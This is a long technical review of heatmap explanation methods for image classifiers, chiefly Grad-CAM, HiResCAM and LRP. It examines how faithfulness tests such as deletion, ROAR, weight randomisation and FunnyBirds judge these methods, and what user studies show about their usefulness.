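The main measurement in the HiResCAM paper is not an independent test of HiResCAM. It is the distance between each heatmap and "the locations the model used", computed for 20 kinds of object. HiResCAM scored 0 every time because, on these networks, the locations used are by definition what HiResCAM computes. Grad-CAM's distances, from 0.63 to 3.03, therefore measure how much its heatmaps differ from HiResCAM's.

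Grad-CAM outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM. Its overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. Draelos and Carin rightly don't treat this as evidence that Grad-CAM gives better explanations. If a classifier recognises trains by the tracks, a correct heatmap should show the tracks, and a method that spreads the highlight over the train hides the problem. Spreading the highlight can also make a network seem to rely on the wrong region. In two examples from chest CT scans, HiResCAM indicated that a network had found lung abnormalities in the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

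### Highlights in a region the network can't use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, modified VGG-16 so that part of the image cannot affect the score. They removed the network's last pooling step and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps to the first fully connected layer. Some pixels in the corresponding part of the image still matter, because convolutional filters overlap and carry their influence up to the remaining rows. But the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the score, so a correct heatmap would give them no importance.

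This dead zone reduced accuracy only slightly. After training on ImageNet, the network's top prediction was correct for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the dead zone. The modified network's heatmaps should be blank in the dead zone.

Each test image had one animal in the upper part and another in the lower part. One set of 100 images joined the upper part of one photograph to the bottom strip of another from the same class. The other set had 100 generated pictures of one animal stacked on another of its kind. For each heatmap, Taimeskhanov and colleagues took the square root of the sum of the squared values in the dead zone, then divided it by the same measure for the whole map. A uniform heatmap would score about 49%.

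| Method | What determines a channel's weight | Joined photos | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, scaled by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Gradients, weighted by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Score after masking the image with the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score after removing the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
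| Opti-CAM | A search for weights that keep the masked image's score high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Leading principal component of the activations | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A heatmap with Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 has about 5% of its squared intensity in the dead zone. The score is not a share of the heatmap's area. That 5% is modest, but it is enough to visibly highlight the wrong animal. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, but they don't do much better because they still apply one weight to each whole feature map. Eigen-CAM, which is closely related to the SVD methods, does worst. It uses no class score, so it shows where the layer is active whether or not later layers use that activity.

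XGrad-CAM fixes half the problem. In the first 2 × 2 example, it assigns all 8 to the top left. In the second, it assigns 4 to each corner, so the total matches the score but half of it is in the wrong place.

The paper also proves a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. All the weights are random except those from the lower half of the feature maps, which are zero. If there are more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image patch isn't blank, including in the lower half, and the lower bound on that value grows with the patch's brightness. This happens because, with random weights, the sum over channels is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU keeps only the positive outcomes, so the average is above zero. We can infer little about trained networks from this, so the experiment matters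 more.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify the theorem's single linear layer by saying that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But ResNet averages its feature maps before that layer, so every position gets the same weight and the bottom rows can't be cut off at that stage. Their result applies to networks like VGG-16, and potentially to ResNet when someone uses Grad-CAM on an earlier layer. We also can't infer from it how often Grad-CAM misplaces evidence in an ordinary VGG-16, where the weights vary by position but no region is cut off.

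HiResCAM's heatmaps are always zero below the cut because the gradient there is zero. But they were blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% was unusable, so they hid a band of more than a third of the image that could affect the score. The proof covers cells in the last feature maps. Each cell draws on a much larger area of the image than the square it covers after enlargement, and neither method shows that area.

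### Coarse grids and the choice of layer

On a 224-pixel image, each cell of VGG-16's 14 × 14 grid covers a square 16 pixels wide. The last feature maps of ResNet-50 are 7 × 7, so its heatmap comes from 49 numbers, one for each square 32 pixels wide. Interpolation makes the heatmap look smooth without adding information. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to help train a segmentation network, the network missed the thin frames of bicycles, and they suggested the low resolution as a cause.

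*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) attributes Grad-CAM's coarse maps, which miss small or faint features, to gradient averaging. Averaging may well make the maps worse, but the variants the paper reviews mostly change the weights. HiResCAM, which doesn't average the gradients, produces a map with the same number of cells at the same layer.

Grad-CAM also works on earlier layers, which have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that its heatmaps located objects less accurately the further the layer was from the output. An early channel might respond to edges all over the picture, with edges on the dog raising the score for "dog" and edges on the sofa lowering it. Grad-CAM gives the whole channel one average weight, which can't represent both effects. When Han and colleagues compared explanation methods, they used 7 × 7 maps for most of the Grad-CAM family because those methods performed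 best at high layers. The exception was LayerCAM, which weights each position separately.

Multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level one also gives fine detail. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with guided backpropagation, a modified gradient, and the combined map highlights a tiger cat's stripes. Draelos and Carin cite work showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. They also cite tests in which the combined maps stayed convincing after the network's weights were randomized. Plain Grad-CAM passed those tests, so the fine detail is less trustworthy than the coarse map.

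### Vision transformers have no obvious feature map

A vision transformer has one token for each square patch of the image and usually an extra class token, which the last layer uses to compute the scores. Attention mixes the tokens in every block, so a token deep in the network no longer describes only its own patch.

To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, a researcher has to choose what to use in place of the feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes six candidates within a single block, including the tokens before attention, the attention matrix and the block's final output. The researcher must also decide what to do with the class token and how to combine attention heads, then arrange the patch tokens in a grid.

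These choices can determine whether Grad-CAM produces a heatmap at all. If the classifier reads only the class token, the patch tokens that leave the last block don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the heatmap computed from them is blank. Taking the tokens before the last block's attention avoids this, and pytorch-grad-cam, a widely used software library, takes them at that point in a block. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or something close to it to vision transformers. Most don't fully specify how, so two heatmaps labeled "Grad-CAM" may come from different calculations.

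In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored best at locating objects on the convolutional networks and most of the transformers when the test was whether the highlight fell inside a box drawn around the object. Checking against the object's exact pixels showed that most of this lead arose because the box test was too easy to separate good maps from rough ones. On transformers with global attention, small changes to the image could also alter both methods' heatmaps considerably. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers.

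### What a rough map is good for

Grad-CAM is cheap. It takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, whereas covering patches of the image one by one and recording each change in the score takes a forward pass per patch. It also needs no retraining, and CAM often does. On VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues got a localisation error of 56.51%, slightly better than CAM's 57.20% on a version of VGG-16 rebuilt to suit it, and the rebuilt network was 3 percentage points worse at classification. (A wrong class counts as a localisation error too, so VGG-16 couldn't have gone below about 30%.)

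The heatmaps also depend on the class, unlike those from LRP's positive-only rules. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for each animal covers that animal. Selvaraju and colleagues then altered the photograph imperceptibly so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, and the maps for the two animals barely got worse. They present this as robustness, but the network now gave "tiger cat" a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A user who saw only the heatmap could not tell, because the rescaling makes the strongest cell equally bright however low the score.

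The Grad-CAM paper gives fairly weak evidence that its heatmaps are faithful to the network. It compares them with the effect of covering patches in 2,510 images and reports a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. CAM scored 0.208 and guided backpropagation 0.168, so all three methods matched poorly, though Grad-CAM did best.

A rough location can still be enough to find a serious fault. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and its accuracy was only 82% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, so the researchers checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%. The improvement confirms that the data were biased, and the researchers could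 find that bias without the heatmaps being right about every cell.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) similarly recommends using CAM for a quick first look at tissue images, then confirming the result with a finer method such as Grad-CAM or LRP, or with a pathologist's annotations. Grad-CAM is a poor choice for confirmation because CAM requires a network that averages its last feature maps, and on such a network Grad-CAM at that layer produces the same heatmap.

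## How can one test whether a heatmap is faithful?

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM by covering patches of an image and comparing the resulting changes in the network's score with the heatmap. Most tests of faithfulness similarly change the image where the heatmap is bright and measure how the network's output changes. Others change the network, or use artificial images whose important parts are known in advance. An unfaithful heatmap can pass any one of these tests.

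### Deleting the brightest pixels

The deletion test, or pixel flipping, ranks an image's pixels by their heatmap values. It replaces the top few per cent with an uninformative value such as grey, records the new class score, and continues down the ranking until no original pixels remain. If the top-ranked pixels mattered, the score falls quickly, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a faster rise in the score is better.

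The blurred-patch experiment by Binder, Weber and colleagues was a version of this test. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and several LRP variants beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. (Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the input.) But guided backpropagation also beat these three methods, even though it tends to reconstruct the input.

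Which method does better can depend on the value that replaces a deleted input. In the small two-input network from the earlier sections, setting x₂ to 0 lowered the score more than setting x₁ to 0, so LRP's basic rule, which ranks x₂ first, does better than the z-plus rule, which ranks x₁ first. If deleting an input instead means setting it to −1, the z-plus rule does better, because deleting x₁ lowers the score from 3 to 0, while deleting x₂ changes nothing, since x₂ is already −1. Images have the same problem. If deleted pixels are painted black, a black cat stays in the image even after its pixels are deleted.

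Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found this instability in real networks when they ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods with a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet images. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. The researchers also proved that the problem exists for linear models. Setting a pixel to zero subtracts its weight times its value from the score, so gradient times input gives the best possible ranking of pixels. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the score by its weight times the noise, whatever the pixel's value, so the plain gradient is best.

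Images with missing pixels are also unlike anything in the training set, so a falling score might only reflect how unfamiliar the image is to the network. Picard and colleagues used the network's own activations to measure how far the altered images were from normal ones. They found that 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal, while 80% of the insertion score came from highly abnormal ones. Insertion ranked the methods more consistently, but they suspect this is because it favours whichever method makes the image look normal again soonest. They also tried existing ways of replacing the missing pixels, including filling the gap with a generative model, but none removed the information without making the image abnormal.

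Even with a perfect replacement, deletion would measure only one kind of importance. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, use a model that outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂ and ignores x₃, with all three inputs set to 1. One heatmap ranks the inputs x₁, x₃, x₂ and another ranks them x₃, x₂, x₁. Both get the same deletion curve, because the output stays at 1 until x₁ and x₂ are both gone, which takes three steps either way. Yet the first heatmap is better, because it puts x₁ first, which is enough to produce the output alone, while the second puts x₃ first, which does nothing. Insertion distinguishes them, because the output reaches 1 after one step for the first heatmap and two for the second.

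Deletion measures whether the highlighted pixels were necessary, and insertion measures whether they were sufficient. When Wang and colleagues compared several methods, including LRP and Grad-CAM, no method was best on both tests.

### Removing pixels and retraining

In a deletion test, accuracy can drop because the altered images are strange to the network, not only because they contain less information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. So the remaining pixels still held most of the information, which the original network couldn't use.

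Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images and measures its accuracy on the modified test images. The process is repeated for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. If the heatmap method is good, the new network's accuracy should fall sharply. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting on three large image collections. The gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only two methods clearly beat random choice, and both combine the gradients from many noisy copies of the image.

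Hooker and colleagues tested neither LRP nor Grad-CAM. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so later papers mostly used small images, and Grad-CAM did well on them. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that Grad-CAM and two versions of its own method clearly outperformed the rest. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also put Grad-CAM among the best. Accuracy didn't drop with Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed.

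That second paper suggested that Grad-CAM might be doing well because its maps are smooth. Once smoothed, the maps from the paper's own method did as well as Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested this directly by blurring heatmaps from nine sources on three datasets. Blurring a finished heatmap cannot add information about the network, but in the paper's 2026 version it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant designed to fix some of ROAR's faults.

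The shape of the removed region seems to be responsible. If a test removes scattered pixels, their neighbours still show roughly what was there. Song and colleagues removed a random half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle. They selected both the pixels and the rectangle without using the network. Grad-CAM's lead on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due in large part to its coarse grid. Blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM's own results, perhaps because its maps are already smooth.

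ROAR's other weakness is that it measures a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose a classifier identifies a bird by its beak, but the tail would do just as well. A correct heatmap highlights the beak. After ROAR removes every beak, the new network learns to use tails, so the correct heatmap scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until all the redundant features are gone, and they test several removal levels partly for this reason.

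ROAR can also give a high score to an unfaithful map. Song and colleagues construct a dataset with two random pixels in which the first pixel is the label. A map that always marks the first pixel gets a perfect ROAR score, and would get it even if the network being explained relied on the second. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue to the label. For example, a bird-shaped hole suggests that the image showed a bird.

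### Randomising the weights

A heatmap that explains what a network learned should change if what it learned is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the heatmap after each step with the original. A second test compares the heatmaps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them.

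"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed its tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, failed. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

The evidence on LRP is indirect, because Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient times input, which matches LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks. Their result depended on how they measured it. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and a rank correlation that ignored signs still showed a resemblance. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. They didn't test LRP's positive-only rules, but the rank-one proof implies that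 those rules are insensitive to the later layers.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. One measure, SSIM, compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures. On an ImageNet classifier, Grad-CAM's SSIM values clustered with those of the two failing methods, at the end of the scale that indicates the least change.

Binder and colleagues object to using SSIM here at all. One factor in its formula is

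(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that produced random noise would therefore get an almost perfect grade. This helps to explain why the noisy gradient methods do so well on this test and smoother LRP maps do badly.

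Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. ResNets have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated strongly with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too. They also quantify their claim that strongly active channels stay influential. Suppose two groups have equally many channels, and the activations in one are at least ten times those in the other. By their theorem, if random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

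These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. But a method whose maps stay the same when every weight is random still fails the test. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, and they recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect.

Even a yes-or-no result can vary with the setup. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depended on how the researchers drew the random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they also depended on the task. An ordinary photograph usually has one prominent object, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. The second study used constructed images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed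 the check on these images because it highlighted the correct object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

### Pictures with a known answer

With those two-object images, unlike photographs, a researcher knows which object the heatmap should highlight. Taimeskhanov and colleagues got a similar advantage by changing the network. They cut off the bottom of VGG-16's feature maps, and Grad-CAM still highlighted animals there.

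*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a dataset made this way. It has 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Software draws every picture, so it can redraw a bird without its beak and leave everything else the same. Half of the 50,000 training images had parts removed at random, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on. That solves the main problem with deleting pixels, and the network doesn't need retraining afterwards.

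For each method, they added up the heatmap's values inside each part of the bird and computed three grades from 0 to 1.

- Completeness measures whether the highlighted parts are enough to identify the species, whether removing them changes the prediction, and whether the heatmap leaves out parts and background objects that don't matter.
- Correctness measures whether the parts' ranking in the heatmap matches the drop in score when the software removes each one. A grade of 0.5 means no correlation.
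- Contrastivity uses two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird in the picture. The heatmap for each species should highlight the parts it shares. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG-16 | Gradient times input | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
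| VGG-16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Vision transformer | Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Vision transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
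| Vision transformer | LRP for transformers | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The last row shows a version of LRP that Chefer, Gur and Wolf designed for vision transformers. It came second among all 24 combinations of method and network. Gradient times input, which represents LRP's basic rule on VGG-16, did much worse, so a single grade for "LRP" would be misleading.

Grad-CAM did far better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, even though its division of the score is exact on ResNet-50. But it divides the score among grid cells, while this benchmark evaluates heatmaps on parts of a bird. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse methods are at a disadvantage because the parts are small. On the vision transformer, Grad-CAM's contrastivity of 0.48 is no better than guessing, so its heatmaps didn't reliably follow the class they were meant to explain.

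Correctness was a weakness for every method. Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on VGG-16, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.5, and 0.55 on ResNet-50, which corresponds to only 0.1. The heatmaps were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. Small differences in the table mean little, because training a second vision transformer changed one method's mean score by 0.039.

The "known answer" is also partly an estimate. Hesse and colleagues know which parts define a species, but not which of those parts a trained network uses. They estimate that by removing parts one at a time, which assumes that each part contributes on its own. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the network, removing just one might not lower the score, and both could appear unimportant. The example of the larger of two inputs has the same problem. Cartoon birds are also much simpler than photographs,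 and the researchers recommend testing on natural images as well.

### Do the tests agree?

Guided backpropagation has failed one randomisation test, passed another, beaten the gradient methods at occlusion and done no better than chance on ROAR. Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM by 0.81 to 0.69 on FunnyBirds with ResNet-50, but Grad-CAM did far better than Integrated Gradients on ROAR with CIFAR-10. These studies used different networks and images, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but surveys that compare the tests more directly also find inconsistent results.

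*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank methods differently. It also cites an experiment in which a deliberately absurd method called Fake-CAM outperformed serious ones on existing measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which draws on work by Tomsett and colleagues, reports that the method one measure ranks highest is often the one another ranks lowest. It advises using several measures and reporting where they conflict.

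Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that some of this conflict is unavoidable. They compare three measures:

- Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the highlighted features remain, so smaller is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when the highlighted features are removed, so larger is better.
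- Infidelity treats the heatmap's values as predictions of how the score will change when the input changes, and averages the squared errors.

Any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For the model that outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂, an explanation that names only x₁ has perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness, and both scores are correct. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately represents the model" is an incomplete requirement unless it specifies what the explanation claims. Because the measures test different claims, averaging them won't settle which method is most faithful.

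This argument explains why deletion and insertion conflict, but it shouldn't be used to excuse every conflict. Nobody who draws a heatmap is claiming that the important pixels form a compact blob, so it is a defect of ROAR that blurring a heatmap improves its score. It is also a defect of a test if a method's rank depends on whether the researcher paints over pixels in grey or black.

The tests also poorly predict whether heatmaps help people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared scores on deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness measure with how useful each method was to users in practice, and found little relationship for any of the three. On ImageNet, none of the methods helped users. A high score is therefore not enough reason to recommend a method, though the measures may still capture faithfulness, since a faithful heatmap can be useless if it doesn't tell people what they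 need to know.

### What a pass shows

Passing the randomisation test shows that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, which is a very weak requirement. A program could pass by using the weights to seed a random number generator and drawing the resulting noise over the image.

A good deletion curve shows that the heatmap ranks pixels in roughly the right order for one kind of replacement, but not that its values are right. For a model that computes 2x₁ + x₂, with both inputs at 1, a heatmap with values of 0.99 and 0.01 gets the same curve as one with the correct two-to-one ratio. A good ROAR result shows that the highlighted pixels held information about the label that a new network couldn't easily recover from the rest of the picture. It doesn't show whether the original network used that information.

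FunnyBirds comes closest to testing the original network's reasoning, but a good score applies only to the combination of method and network tested. Grad-CAM's mean score was 0.86 on VGG-16 but 0.69 on ResNet-50 for the same birds. All these scores are averages over many images, so a doctor looking at a heatmap of one scan can't tell from them whether the method worked on that scan.

A failed test is often easier to interpret than a passed one. If a heatmap highlights parts of the image that the network provably can't use, or stays the same when every weight is random, it is wrong about that network even if it scores well on other tests. A failure is harder to interpret when the test itself could have caused it, as when a heatmap of scattered pixels gets a low ROAR score. Blurring the heatmap and running ROAR again would show how much of that score was due to the shape of the removed regions.

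## Can explanations of single predictions add up to an account of the whole network?

A heatmap describes only one image, even if it passes every test of faithfulness. Barrancos criticizes LRP and Grad-CAM for this, and Buhrmester and colleagues similarly wrote in 2019 that post-hoc methods "say less about the whole model in general". People still often draw wider conclusions from heatmaps. An engineer who has seen heatmaps highlight the dog in 20 photographs will probably expect the same in the next one.

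### From one image to a slightly different one

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some widely used attribution methods can't reliably support inferences from one image to a slightly altered copy, which is a much smaller step than going from single predictions to the whole network.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if, for any baseline, its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and the model's average output over the baseline. The baseline can be a single input, such as a black image, or a collection, such as the training set. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients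 and SHAP have both properties. SHAP gives each feature its average effect on the output over every possible order of adding the features.

When a model has a single input x and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(0). Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2, while another's rises from 0 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 1 and then falls to 2 at x = 2. At x = 2, the attribution is 2 for both models, but increasing x slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

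The theorem extends this to any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart, such as an output that rises with a feature and one that ignores it. Whatever rule the user applies to the attribution, its worst-case success rates for the two behaviours can't add up to more than 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves. The theorem requires models flexible enough to include the counterexamples, which ReLU networks of moderate size are. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials whose researchers took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. They may still be right, but the theorem shows that near-zero attributions don't guarantee it.

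This theorem doesn't cover LRP or Grad-CAM. LRP divides up the score itself rather than using a baseline, so its total can't match the required difference for every baseline. Its z-plus rule also isn't linear. In the microphone example, where the model outputs x₁ − x₂ and the inputs are 4 and 3, the rule gives x₁ a relevance of 1, but it would give x₁ 4 if the model output x₁ alone. Grad-CAM isn't complete because it discards negative totals and rescales the rest.

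LRP's basic rule comes closest to being covered by the theorem. In a ReLU network without biases, a black image (all zeros) scores zero, and the rule gives the same result as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. But such a network is too restricted for the theorem to apply, because doubling every pixel value doubles the output, so the output can't rise and then fall as it does in the second model above.

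Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. In a ReLU network, dividing the basic rule's relevance by the pixel's value recovers that gradient, unless the pixel is zero. This gives the basic rule a real but limited advantage over SHAP. The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients almost always performed near chance. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets. The test considered one pixel at a time, which few people do when reading a heatmap, so its results are better evidence about predicting small changes than about finding objects.

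Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs instead. They calculate that about 20,000 runs could establish whether a ten-pixel watermark matters, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The calculation assumes that there is a limit on how fast the output can change and that the user already suspects the watermark. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

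### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations when the user doesn't suspect that the network relies on an irrelevant cue. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, after adding such a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images made the network predict that class more than 85% of the time. For the normal networks used as a comparison, the figure was below 10%.

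The four heatmap methods tested were the gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. LRP and Grad-CAM were not tested. On hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from the networks that used the tag resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with SSIM scores of 0.65 to 0.81. But heatmaps from the normal networks, which didn't use the tag, also resembled the ideal map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

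The researchers then compared the two networks' heatmaps for X-rays without the tag, since a user who doesn't suspect the fault might look only at those. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal the fault. By their own scale, though, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so most of the heatmaps did differ. A user with only one network couldn't see that difference, and a faithful heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

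TCAV had the same trouble, although its results apply to a class instead of one prediction. It measures how strongly the class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but its scores for other concepts did not reveal the problem. Like the heatmaps, it had difficulty detecting the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

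In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. For classifiers that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not the researchers had warned people about such cues. The heatmaps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Only the group given both TCAV explanations and a warning rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

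*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may avoid this failure, and proposes a measure of how well any type of explanation detects unknown cues.

### Can people predict what the network will do?

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 people each to test whether explanations help users judge predictions. In one task, people saw a bird classifier's prediction with its Grad-CAM heatmap and decided whether the prediction was right. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

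In another task, they saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, one for each of four unnamed classes, and chose the one they thought belonged to the correct class. They were right 71.2% of the time when the network had classified the photograph correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it hadn't. Guessing would get 25%, so the heatmaps were almost useless for photographs the network got wrong.

People did somewhat better at identifying which class the network had chosen, with 69.2% accuracy when the network was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong. Rescaling the Grad-CAM heatmaps makes this task harder because it hides which class scored highest.

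*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to make fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and for hiding activation values that the network uses. This criticism concerns HIVE's tests of networks that compare images with stored examples, and applies less to its Grad-CAM results. A more relevant limitation is that most participants were not experts. Kim and colleagues say that an ideal study would use people who do the task in practice, such as bird experts.

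HIVE tests whether a heatmap helps with the image it explains. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can learn a general rule from several heatmaps and apply it to new images. The study recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions. Some groups also saw heatmaps, and a control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the network. All participants then predicted the network's output for seven new images without heatmaps.

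| Task | No heatmaps | Control maps | Gradient times input | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 67.9% | 84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 62.6% | 54.1% |

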